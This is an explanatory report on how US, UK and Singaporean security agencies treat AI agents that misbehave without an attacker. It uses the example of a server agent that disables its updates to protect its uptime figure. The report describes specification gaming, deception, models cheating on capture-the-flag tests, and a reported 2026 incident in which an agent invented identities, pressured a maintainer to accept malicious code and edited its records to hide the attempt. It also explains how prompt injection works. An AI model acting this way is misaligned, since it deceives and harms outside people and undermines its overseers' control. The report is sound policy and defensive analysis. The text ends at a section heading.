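# How US, UK, EU and Singaporean security agencies treat AI agents that misbehave without an attacker

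## What it means for an agent's misbehaviour to be in scope

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through software tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which writes text for a person to act on, an agent can send an email, edit a file or change a server setting itself. In 2025 and 2026, government agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Singapore published their first guidance on securing such systems. Security agencies rightly think first of attackers, since an attacker who tricks an agent can use everything the agent can reach. But an agent can also do damage when nobody has tampered with it, by pursuing its task in a way its owner never wanted. The agencies differ on whether security guidance should cover this kind of misbehaviour.

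Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed such incidents with "rogue" agents, though these may not apply to businesses that do not test the most advanced cyber models.

The comparison involves nine bodies:

- CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
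- NSA, the US National Security Agency, gathers signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests commercial AI systems from within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.
- NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is the public-facing arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.
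- The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's technology ministry, tests advanced AI models.
- ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, advises EU institutions and member states.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models.
- CSA, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, leads the country's cyber defence.
- IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, regulates telecoms and media and publishes frameworks for AI governance.

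By October 2026, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an executive order from President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence" across the US government. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes the renaming from inside NASA. In recent American documents, "SI agent" means AI agent.

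### How an agent works and what security protects

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software around the model that supplies it with tools. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools, then writes a command. The scaffolding runs the command and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or something else stops the process.

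This design has two consequences for security. The model receives whatever the agent reads, such as a web page or an incoming email, as text alongside its instructions. The model also chooses the steps, within its permissions, while the owner may supply little more than the goal.

Information security traditionally protects three properties. The U.S. Code defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Neither these definitions nor the statute's definition of an incident refers to an attacker. An incident is an event that jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority, or one that violates the law, security policies or acceptable-use policies.

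Older risk guidance is similarly broad. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* lists human error, structural failures and disasters as sources of threat alongside hostile attacks. In its example, a server could go offline because of an outside attacker, a malicious administrator, an administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. A *Sample Glossary* of security terms, drawing on the International Organization for Standardization, includes processes as well as individuals among the "entities" that may lack authorisation, so a software agent can be the unauthorised party. An agency that confines its advice on agents to attacks does so by choice, since the field's basic definitions do not require it.

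### One server, three causes

A short example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from five countries, concerns an agent with the task of maximising a system's uptime, the share of time for which it is running. Security updates often require a reboot, and each reboot costs uptime. The agent switches the updates off, and known weaknesses in the software stay open. Suppose that the system is a company's server. At least three different stories could lead to the same setting:

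- (a) Planted email: the agent reads the support mailbox, where an attacker has sent a message with a hidden instruction to turn updates off. The agent complies.
- (b) Misread instruction: the operator writes "no interruptions this month", meaning that reboots should wait for the night. The model takes the sentence as a ban on updates.
- (c) Reboot avoidance: nobody mentions updates. The model finds that updates cause reboots and that reboots lower the uptime figure, and it removes the cause.

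Variant (a), attacker-induced misbehaviour, is harmful action by an agent that results from someone's manipulation. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. Attackers can also interfere earlier, by poisoning the data a model learns from or by building in a backdoor, a hidden trigger for behaviour they choose.

Variants (b) and (c) are model-initiated misbehaviour, meaning that the agent causes harm through its own pursuit of a task, with no attacker. US agencies made nearly the same distinction in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary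 directed it, and a footnote counts prompt injection and deliberate backdoors as instructed. Variant (c) fits this definition well, but variant (b) fits less clearly, because an operator whose sentence could fairly mean "no updates" has arguably directed the agent to turn them off.

Misuse is separate from misbehaviour because a misused agent does what its operator wants, as when a criminal uses one to break into other people's networks. NIST left this kind of misuse out of its request for information.

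### Misreading, gaming and deceiving

Model-initiated misbehaviour covers several failures that call for different remedies. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, treats misinterpreted instructions separately from specification gaming. In one of its examples of misinterpretation, an agent deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". A clearer instruction, or a question to the user before the deletion, would probably have prevented the loss.

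Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated goal while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had gathered around 60 examples, give the standard account in *Specification gaming* (2020). In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to how the task was specified, not to the learning algorithm.

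Rewording helps less here than it does with a misread instruction. To close the Lego loophole, the designers would also have to require that the top face be above the bottom one and that the red block line up with the blue, and they could easily forget one of these conditions. If the owner in variant (c) added "keep updates on", the agent might postpone each reboot indefinitely, so the updates would never take effect. Its uptime figure is a misaligned objective, a goal that the agent pursues and that differs from what its developer or user intended. Krakovna and colleagues concede that no objective test separates an undesirable loophole from a welcome new solution, since both are unexpected ways to reach the stated goal.

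Deception concerns what the agent communicates about its conduct. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) uses a narrow working definition, in which the model, under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false. Variant (c) would become deception if the agent reported that all updates were current, or switched them back on for the day of an audit. Deception is sometimes hard to distinguish from gaming. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator believed it had grasped the object. This deceived the evaluator, but the reward for satisfying the evaluator is enough to explain the behaviour. Deception matters to security agencies because it undermines oversight itself. Loss of control, the most extreme category, is a situation in which people can no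 longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), separates mistakes from misalignment by whether the AI knows it is causing harm. A mistake is harm that the AI does not realise it is causing, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm that the AI causes knowingly, against the developer's intent. The paper separates the two because their remedies differ. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works against mistakes. For misalignment, the paper proposes better training and oversight, backed by a second line of defence that treats the AI as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring.

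Under this scheme, variant (b) is a mistake. Variant (c) is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the model in any sense knew that the owner would object, and Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include learned, almost instinctive biases. An investigator would have trouble determining this, because the same command appears in the server's log in all three variants.

### What depends on scope

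Scope first determines which threats a security team models, meaning the routes to harm it lists before deploying the agent. A team that considers only attackers will identify the mailbox as the way in and filter incoming messages. The filter may stop variant (a) but does nothing about the other two. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that failures arising in normal operation with harmless inputs require architectural changes and runtime checks, because cleaning the inputs cannot remove them.

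Testers design their tests around the listed threats. In a hijacking test, they plant an instruction in material the agent reads and record whether the agent obeys it. The agent in variant (c) could pass every such test. To catch it, testers would have to set a task with a tempting shortcut and no attacker, then check how the agent reached its score as well as the score itself.

Scope also affects which incidents governments hear about. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, describes incident reporting as formal notice to an authority of a "qualifying" incident, so what gets reported depends on what qualifies. On the same date, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented a working definition that NIST shared with a CISA playbook, in which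 the AI is the victim or target. In variant (c) the AI is neither. The October practices fill much of this gap, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat the AI system as the source of a control incident and include notifying government among their ten practices. However, these practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They "may also apply" to organisations that deploy such agents, so they give the owner of our server only weak encouragement to report anything.

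The remaining issue is responsibility. A hijacking has an offender, even if nobody catches them, whereas variant (c) involves only a chain of firms and people: the model's developer, the company that built the scaffolding, the owner who set the goal and the administrator who granted the permission. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists this "accountability gap", harm with no identifiable liable party, as a separate failure. Agencies that name the risk in their guidance can at least assign someone to watch for it.

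### Four places to look and four grades

Agencies rarely say in a single sentence whether an agent's misbehaviour is in scope, so a reader has to look in four places. The scope statement sets out which risks a document covers and which it leaves out. The threat list is more concrete, and can be narrower or wider than the scope statement. The recommended controls show which failures the advice would stop in practice. A filter for prompt injection helps only with variant (a), whereas denying the agent permission to change update settings prevents it from switching off updates in any variant. Public notices about incidents show which events an agency considered worth a warning.

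The notices are the weakest evidence of the four. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from around the start of December, warns of numerous incidents in which attackers used agents to speed up intrusions. These incidents are misuse, and the advice covers exposed systems, patches and logins. But an agency can warn only of what it has seen or heard about, so the lack of warnings about model-initiated misbehaviour may mean only that nobody reported any.

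This report uses four grades to rate what appears in each place. The grades are meant to help readers compare, and no agency uses them.

| Grade | What earns it | Variant (c), reboot avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Named in scope | The document lists model-initiated misbehaviour among the risks it covers | Covered as a failure of the agent |
| Covered by effect | The document covers such misbehaviour only where it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability | Covered if the missing updates endanger data or service |
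| Covered by shared safeguards | The document does not claim the risk, but its recommended controls would also limit it | Not mentioned, though tight permissions would prevent it |
| Excluded | The document rules the risk out, or neither its threats nor its controls reach it | Not covered |

"Covered by effect" needs the most care. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's first AI incident exercise dealt with events that actually or imminently jeopardise the three properties, in the AI system or in systems connected with it, and that disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. Such events don't require an attacker. Yet variant (c) might still fall outside, because on the day the agent switches off the updates, no data leaks and availability, if anything, improves. The danger lies in the future, and whether it is "imminent" depends on how soon someone exploits a vulnerability that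 an update would have fixed. The second limb of the statutory definition would cover the case sooner if the company has a policy requiring updates.

A test based on effect also fails to cover harm outside computing. NIST, NSA and CISA cite unauthorised financial transactions and the manipulation of physical machinery as control incidents that need not be cybersecurity incidents.

One document can get different grades in different sections. Its scope statement may limit the guidance to attacks, which excludes variant (c), while its chapter on controls recommends tight permissions and human approval for risky changes, which would have stopped it. Conversely, a threat list may name specification gaming while every control that follows is a defence against hijacking. An owner who relied on that list would know about the risk but have no advice on how to address it.

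## United Kingdom, 2025: the cyber security centre and the renamed AI institute

Two British bodies could plausibly take responsibility for an agent that switches off its server's updates to protect its uptime figure. The AI Security Institute studies what advanced models can do and are inclined to do, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on protecting their systems. In 2025 only the institute openly covered harm that starts with the model, while the NCSC wrote about attackers. The NCSC warned of unpredictable agents in May 2026. That August, after several incidents, including one during the institute's testing, it published detailed advice on agents that act in unintended ways.

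### What ministers changed and what they kept

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists the kinds of risk behind the new name: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve a person using AI to do harm, and the press release does not mention loss of control. The government also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but in the same sentence spoke of protecting citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions".

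Read alone, the press release could suggest that the institute's remit no longer covered misbehaviour that starts with the model. Ten days later Kyle restored it, at least in words. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and accepted that risks may come not only from malicious actors but also "from the models themselves". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) made the same point and added that the institute "will be critical to this mission", which turned a general remark about AI into a task for a particular body. Still, he placed these dangers among the risks "of tomorrow", and both texts discuss them after weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

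Critics of the change were mostly worried about bias. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objecting that the government had cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Birtwistle connected the new name with Britain's refusal to sign the declaration of that month's AI summit in Paris, and saw a pivot from safety towards national security. Kyle maintained that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", but Birtwistle pointed out that the government had earlier promised to address wider harms through the institute. The remit probably did narrow by losing work on unfair treatment, but it still covered misaligned models. The institute's research plan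 from that spring is much more explicit about them than Kyle was.

### The institute's remit in its own words

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, sets out six areas of risk. Three cover misuse of AI in cyber-attacks, science and crime, one covers AI that manipulates people, and one covers the effects of AI's spread through society. The remaining area, "Autonomous Systems", includes "systems taking harmful action without meaningful human oversight". This can happen without an attacker, so the agenda's grade is "named in scope".

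Staff in this area investigate whether a model could get around the restrictions people place on it (capability) and whether it tends to try (propensity). For the server agent, a capability test might instruct the model to hide that updates are off and measure how well it does so. A propensity test would ask only for high uptime and record what the model does. An agent can do well on the capability test and never misbehave in practice, or misbehave often but clumsily. Variant (c), reboot avoidance, is a matter of propensity.

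In the agenda, however, the AI Security Institute gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and it describes its concern with autonomous systems in terms of catastrophe. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, published a day later, uses similar language. It says the team works on systems that are not under human control and that autonomously pursue a course of action which "could lead to egregious harm". Variant (c) is the kind of failure this team works on, but one company's unpatched server is much less serious than egregious harm.

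The institute's work on "Societal Resilience", new in 2025, comes closer to everyday deployments. The institute plans to track unreliable AI outputs that endanger health or security, instability caused by many agents interacting, and risks to critical national infrastructure from AI built into core systems. If thousands of server agents skipped their updates, its researchers would have reason to notice. But they study patterns across businesses and sectors, and their first aim is to inform policymakers.

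Ministers have continued to treat loss of control as the institute's subject. A parliamentary question in February 2026 concerned how the government coordinates its preparations for loss of control. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied in March that models could pose new risks by behaving in "unintended or unforeseen ways", and pointed to the institute's research.

### Funding and tests

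The institute also funds outside researchers through a grant programme, the Alignment Project, whose scope is given in *Our priority research areas* as "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". The programme is therefore clearly "named in scope". Applicants have to address one of two challenges: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, or designing systems that do not attempt them. In the server example, the first would mean locking the update settings, and the second would mean building an agent that leaves them alone. The institute explains the urgency in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, warning that capabilities are advancing faster than the means to control them, for both misuse and loss of control.

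Its capability tests start from a feared outcome. Staff identify the skills a model would need to cause it, build mock websites and networks, and test each skill separately, before and after a model's release. For self-replication, in which an AI copies itself onto other computers without human help, the research agenda reports a set of 50 tasks. One tests whether a model can secretly copy out a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, while doing a legitimate job.

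The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of such testing and finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. It has a chapter on loss of control. The institute sorts its autonomy tasks into three groups: skills that come before more hazardous ones, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. A model that completes one of the simplified tasks has shown only part of a dangerous ability in an artificial setting, and the result does not show whether it would use that ability unasked.

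Some of the evidence about what models do unasked comes from tests that the AI Security Institute designed for another purpose. In its cyber evaluations, a model must break into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Some models cheat by getting the flag in a way the testers did not intend, which is specification gaming, like the robot arm's trick with the Lego block. Staff read the transcripts by hand, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It expects the problem to grow, because more capable models may find less obvious ways to cheat or make more effort to hide their cheating.

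### The July 2026 incident

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system on 28 July 2026 through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. Researchers had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent works through a security challenge. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. They gave the agents open internet access for downloading tools and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

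In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The actions were less varied than these rates suggest, because most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

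That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

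No attacker had planted an instruction, and nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to the institute, the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the permitted limits. Those runs resemble variant (b), the misread instruction, because the operators' wording was partly at fault. But agents also exceeded the limits in runs where they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The operators had not specifically forbidden them to deceive people or to use the internet for such purposes, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

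The incident shows that agents can behave this way, but it is weak evidence of how often a company should expect it, because the task was offensive from the start, the filters were off, and the institute cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The institute clearly treats such behaviour as a security matter, since it declared a security incident over something the agents had done of their own accord. It is analysing the incident as both a cyber security problem and an alignment problem.

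### What the NCSC published

The NCSC approached the subject from conventional computer security. In January 2025 the technology ministry published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, and the European standards body ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on it. The code presents AI as different from other software partly because of two kinds of attack, data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Several of its 13 principles would still help against an agent that misbehaves on its own. They ask organisations to keep people responsible for the system, to give it only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to monitor its behaviour. An owner who followed them would probably have denied the server agent control over updates, or noticed the change soon afterwards. Both documents belong under "covered by shared safeguards".

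The standard visibly influenced the NCSC's main 2025 statement on AI models that use tools, a post by David C from 8 December called *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The post disputes a comparison that many security specialists make between the two attacks. In SQL injection, the older attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this completely by making the database treat whatever is typed there as data. They cannot do the same for a language model, because it only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. If a job applicant hides an instruction to approve their CV in the CV itself, a model that screens applications may therefore follow it.

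In a post, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with privileges that an outsider can always trick it into misusing. His advice, aligned to the ETSI standard, is to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage with safeguards outside the model.

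Every threat in the post has an attacker behind it, so variant (c) could only be "covered by shared safeguards", and the safeguards protect against it unevenly:

- Fixed limits on what the system may do, enforced by ordinary software, work whatever the agent's reason for acting. They would stop the server agent.
- A rule that the model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is reading would defeat the planted email in variant (a). It does nothing in variant (c), where the agent reads nothing from an outsider.
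- Watching for failed tool calls can expose an attacker who needs several attempts to perfect an injection. An agent that already has permission to switch off updates succeeds the first time.

The NCSC widened its position on 15 May 2026, when *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* introduced the joint guidance it had signed with the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies. In the text, which New Business reposted, the NCSC recommends starting small, using agents only for low-risk tasks and applying established security controls from the outset. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC warned of unpredictable behaviour as well as excessive access. According to DIGIT, it also cautioned that one failure in a poorly designed agent could become a serious incident, and said, "If you cannot understand, monitor or contain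 an agent's actions, it is not ready".

Unpredictable behaviour and design failures can occur without an attacker, which is just enough to count as "named in scope". The wording is loose, though, because "unpredictable" could describe an agent that makes random errors. The server agent in variant (c) instead follows its goal consistently, and an owner who knew how it weighed uptime could have predicted the result.

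By August the NCSC was much more specific. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that on 4 August Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded to incidents in tests of advanced models on the open internet. He spoke of models "carrying out unsanctioned actions and, in some cases, human-like deceptive behaviour", and warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

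The NCSC followed with practical advice on 20 August, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* and described in detail in Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC wants organisations to plan for agents that behave in unintended ways, and warns that an agent "may interpret instructions and goals in literal or unexpected ways". This warning comes close to describing both misread instructions and specification gaming in plain language. Of everything the NCSC has published under its own name, this advice has the strongest claim to being "named in scope".

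If the owner in the server example followed its recommendations, they would list before deployment what the agent may and may not do, including "red lines" such as never touching the update settings. The instructions would tell the agent when to stop and ask for approval. Important limits would be repeated during a long task, because an agent can lose them when software condenses its earlier text to save space. The agent would have its own identity and only the permissions the task requires. A named person would be responsible for it, and staff could halt it immediately. The NCSC warns against relying on prompts alone, so the permissions have to block changes to the update settings even if the agent ignores the red line.

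Much of the remaining advice is about isolation. The NCSC describes four levels of network restriction, from open access to no access, and a similar scale for separating the agent from other computing work. These measures would work well against incidents like the institute's, where the agents reached outsiders through an open connection. They would help less in variant (c), where the damage happens on the server the agent is supposed to manage.

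### How the two bodies divide the work

The NCSC is part of GCHQ and has the same legal basis. Under section 3 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, GCHQ's functions include advising on cryptography and other matters relating to the protection of information. This function does not require an attacker, so the NCSC can also advise on an agent that exposes or corrupts data by itself. The NCSC chose to focus only on attackers in its 2025 writing. Companies do not have to follow its advice.

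The AI Security Institute has no statute of its own. It is a unit of the technology ministry, and the minister can easily widen or narrow its remit by instruction. Kyle redirected it in the February 2025 letter, telling it to take a leading role in testing models wherever they come from. The institute depends on companies' cooperation for access to the models it tests.

The two bodies work together, but the ministerial documents from the renaming do not set out a formal division of labour, and none of Kyle's texts mentions a memorandum between them or a rule about which one handles a given incident. Kyle called the NCSC the "national technical authority for cyber security, including AI" and said that the institute would build on its expertise. In practice, they have cooperated most visibly where there is an attacker. The institute's research agenda lists the NCSC as a partner in its work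 on cyber misuse and on safeguards against hostile users, while its chapter on autonomous systems describes outside contacts only with AI developers and the wider research community. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post by the two bodies on using AI to defend networks.

The institute mainly looks at models and deals with the companies that build them, giving priority to the most serious risks, while the NCSC mainly looks at systems and deals with the organisations that run them. When an ordinary company's agent misbehaves without an attacker, the problem starts in the model but the damage occurs in the system, and it is usually far from catastrophic.

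### Does either body cover the company's server?

There is a good argument that neither body fully covers the server's case. The institute covers the right cause, but at a severity the server will never reach, and it does not supervise the companies that deploy agents. Its incident report recommends that ordinary businesses use the NCSC's Early Warning service and Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic security controls, but both mainly defend against intruders. The NCSC's August advice covers the right cause at the right severity, but it is interim and voluntary. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026) explains that the advice is addressed to those who build the environments in which agents operate. A small firm that rents a ready-made server agent may never read it, and may have no access to the settings it discusses.

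The opposite argument is that the arrangement worked in the summer of 2026. The institute discovered that agents could deceive and attack outsiders without being told to. Twenty-three days after the alert, the NCSC had published practical advice for organisations of every size. One body can study causes while the other writes advice, provided that findings pass between them, as they did here. The NCSC also does not need a theory of misaligned objectives to help the firm, because tight permissions and human approval of risky changes protect the server whether the agent misread its instructions or gamed its goal.

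The second argument is the better one for the period since August 2026, because the NCSC now advises owners on agents that misbehave by themselves. That argument does not hold for 2025. From the renaming in February 2025 until the post of May 2026, the institute was researching the problem, but the NCSC's own writing on agents dealt with hijacking. The firm could have followed that writing closely without learning that its agent might switch off the updates unprompted. The present coverage may not last. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the August advice, and it will have to decide again whether to include agents that nobody has attacked.

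## Singapore, October 2025 to June 2026: AI safety set aside, rogue actions included

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published draft advice on securing agents on 22 October 2025, several weeks before the NCSC's post on prompt injection, and issued the final version on 17 June 2026. CSA sets AI safety aside in its scope statement but then treats "rogue actions" by agents, including some that no attacker caused, as one of its two main concerns. Another Singaporean body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers unintended behaviour more openly in a framework for organisations that deploy agents.

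### What CSA leaves out

CSA's advice is an addendum to its October 2024 Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems. CSA wrote all three for "system owners", the organisations that run AI systems. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) explains that the measures are voluntary and may not suit every organisation.

The scope statement limits the addendum to cybersecurity threats and risks. CSA writes that it "does not specifically address AI safety", fairness, transparency or inclusion, though some of its controls may help with these. The addendum also excludes the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks and scams. Based on this statement alone, an agent that switches off its server's updates to protect its uptime figure would be "covered by shared safeguards".

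The exclusion in the addendum uses almost the same words as CSA's 2024 Guidelines, which deal with AI systems in general. It is therefore weak evidence that CSA considered misbehaving agents and decided against covering them. The exclusion is also limited, since a document can touch on a subject without addressing it "specifically".

CSA's stated purpose, however, suggests that its guidance should cover agents that misbehave without an attacker. In *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the page that accompanies the addendum, CSA writes that users need to trust that AI "functions as originally intended" and that the systems remain secure. An agent that leaves known weaknesses open to improve its score is not functioning as its owner intended, even if nobody has broken in.

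### Rogue actions

CSA's threat section covers more than its scope statement suggests. According to Baker McKenzie, the two primary risks are rogue actions, in which agents perform unintended or harmful tasks, and the disclosure of sensitive data. CSA accepts that rogue actions can come from a simple misunderstanding as well as from an attack. "Rogue" here describes what the agent did, whatever the cause, but the five countries' joint guidance of May 2026 uses the word differently.

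All three versions of the server story fit this description. In variant (a), the planted email, an attacker causes the rogue action. Variant (b), the misread instruction, is the simple misunderstanding that CSA has in mind. Variant (c), reboot avoidance, is a little harder to place, because the agent understood its target and the target itself was the problem. But the action still counts as unintended, because the owner did not mean for the agent to switch off the updates. The threat section is therefore rated "named in scope".

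CSA may be using "AI safety" to mean a separate research field that studies what values models have and whether they produce harmful content. That would explain how the addendum can set AI safety aside and still warn owners about an agent that deletes the wrong files. But owners have to infer this, and someone who reads only as far as the scope statement could reasonably conclude that the addendum doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes.

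### Three threats from the OWASP list

CSA borrows the detail of its threat section from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an industry group best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web software. Most of the threats in OWASP's numbered list for agents involve an attacker, who might poison the agent's memory, steal its identity or flood it with work. Three entries deal with an agent that ends up doing the wrong thing.

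| OWASP threat | What goes wrong | Does it need an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| T6, intent breaking and goal manipulation | Someone redirects the agent's goals or its planning | Yes |
| T7, misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent takes harmful or forbidden actions, or deceives people, to reach its objective | No |
| T13, rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring | Usually, since something has to compromise the agent or build it to do harm |

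T7 is the most relevant entry in CSA's threat list because it covers both specification gaming and deception. It is also the clearest sign that the list extends beyond misunderstandings, such as an agent misreading "no interruptions", to agents that break a rule because it prevents them from reaching their objective.

OWASP's mitigations for T7 would vary in how well they worked on the server. Training models to recognise and refuse harmful tasks would not help, because keeping a server running is a harmless task that the agent has no reason to refuse. Requiring human confirmation for high-risk actions would stop the agent if the owner had put update settings on the high-risk list. Policy restrictions would also stop it if ordinary software enforces them. Logging and monitoring would show the change afterwards to anyone who looked.

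The remaining advice on T7 concerns deception. OWASP suggests comparing an agent's behaviour across situations, checking whether its statements are true, and having testers try to provoke inconsistencies between its stated reasoning and its actions. These checks would catch a server agent that falsely reported all updates as current. They would find nothing in the original version of variant (c), because the agent never lies.

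OWASP's advice on T6 has a less obvious gap. It recommends a second model that audits the agent and flags large departures from its goal, since these may indicate manipulation. The auditor has a fair chance of catching the planted-email variant, because obeying a stranger's message has little to do with uptime. In variant (c), however, the agent's plan matches its instruction to maximise uptime, so the auditor would have no departure to flag. To detect the problem, it would need a record of what else the owner wanted, and if the owner had written that down, the agent might not have gone wrong.

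For T13, OWASP advises owners to restrict what agents can do on their own and to monitor them continuously. Although T13 involves an attacker, this advice probably protects the server better in practice than the audit for T6, because it limits the agent's permissions. T13 also introduces a second use of "rogue" into CSA's document. A rogue agent under T13 is malicious or compromised, while a rogue action may come from a benign agent that nobody has tampered with. Security staff who read the two terms together could easily assume that rogue actions are what compromised agents do.

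### Scoring the risk in ScamSeer

CSA illustrates its advice with worked examples, including coding assistants, a client onboarding system and a fraud-detection system called ScamSeer. Owners tend to copy examples, and a company with little experience of agents is more likely to adapt the filled-in risk table than to reason from the definitions.

One row in the ScamSeer table deals with unintended actions, and its title is broad enough to cover misbehaviour that starts with the model. CSA takes the risk seriously, scoring its impact at 4 and its likelihood at 3. But it justifies the likelihood score by the possibility of malicious tools, meaning software that an attacker has built or altered to mislead the agent.

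The choice affects what the owner does next. Suppose the owner multiplies the two scores, as many risk methods do, and gets 12. The owner then vets every tool, blocks the unapproved ones and lowers the likelihood to 1. The product falls to 4, so the row appears to need no more work, but the model is still just as likely to misjudge a case. A fraud-detection agent rated by the number of scams it catches, for example, might start flagging honest customers even if its tools work perfectly.

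There is a case for CSA's approach. An example has to be short, and malicious tools may well be the most probable cause of unintended actions in a system like ScamSeer. Security teams also have more experience estimating how often attackers succeed than how often a model will game its goal, and an owner may have no figures at all for the latter. Still, CSA could have named both causes in the same cell. The row's title makes it "named in scope", but its reasoning covers only attacks, which shows that CSA had added to its list of threats without yet changing how it estimates them.

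CSA's method for finding risks also focuses on attackers. CSA tells owners to map the agent's workflow and identify "where threat actors could potentially exploit vulnerabilities". For the server, the map would run from the support mailbox to the model, and then to the tool that changes settings. An owner looking for threat actors would mark the mailbox, because a stranger can send a message to it. In variant (c), however, the trouble starts at the settings tool and involves no stranger.

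In the addendum, CSA also has owners assess risks by the agent's capabilities, which gives them another way to find the control. If they list "can change update settings" as a capability and consider how it might go wrong, they arrive at the same control in all three variants. This part of the addendum helps owners most against an agent nobody has attacked, but only if they apply it without the threat actors in mind.

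### From the draft to the final text

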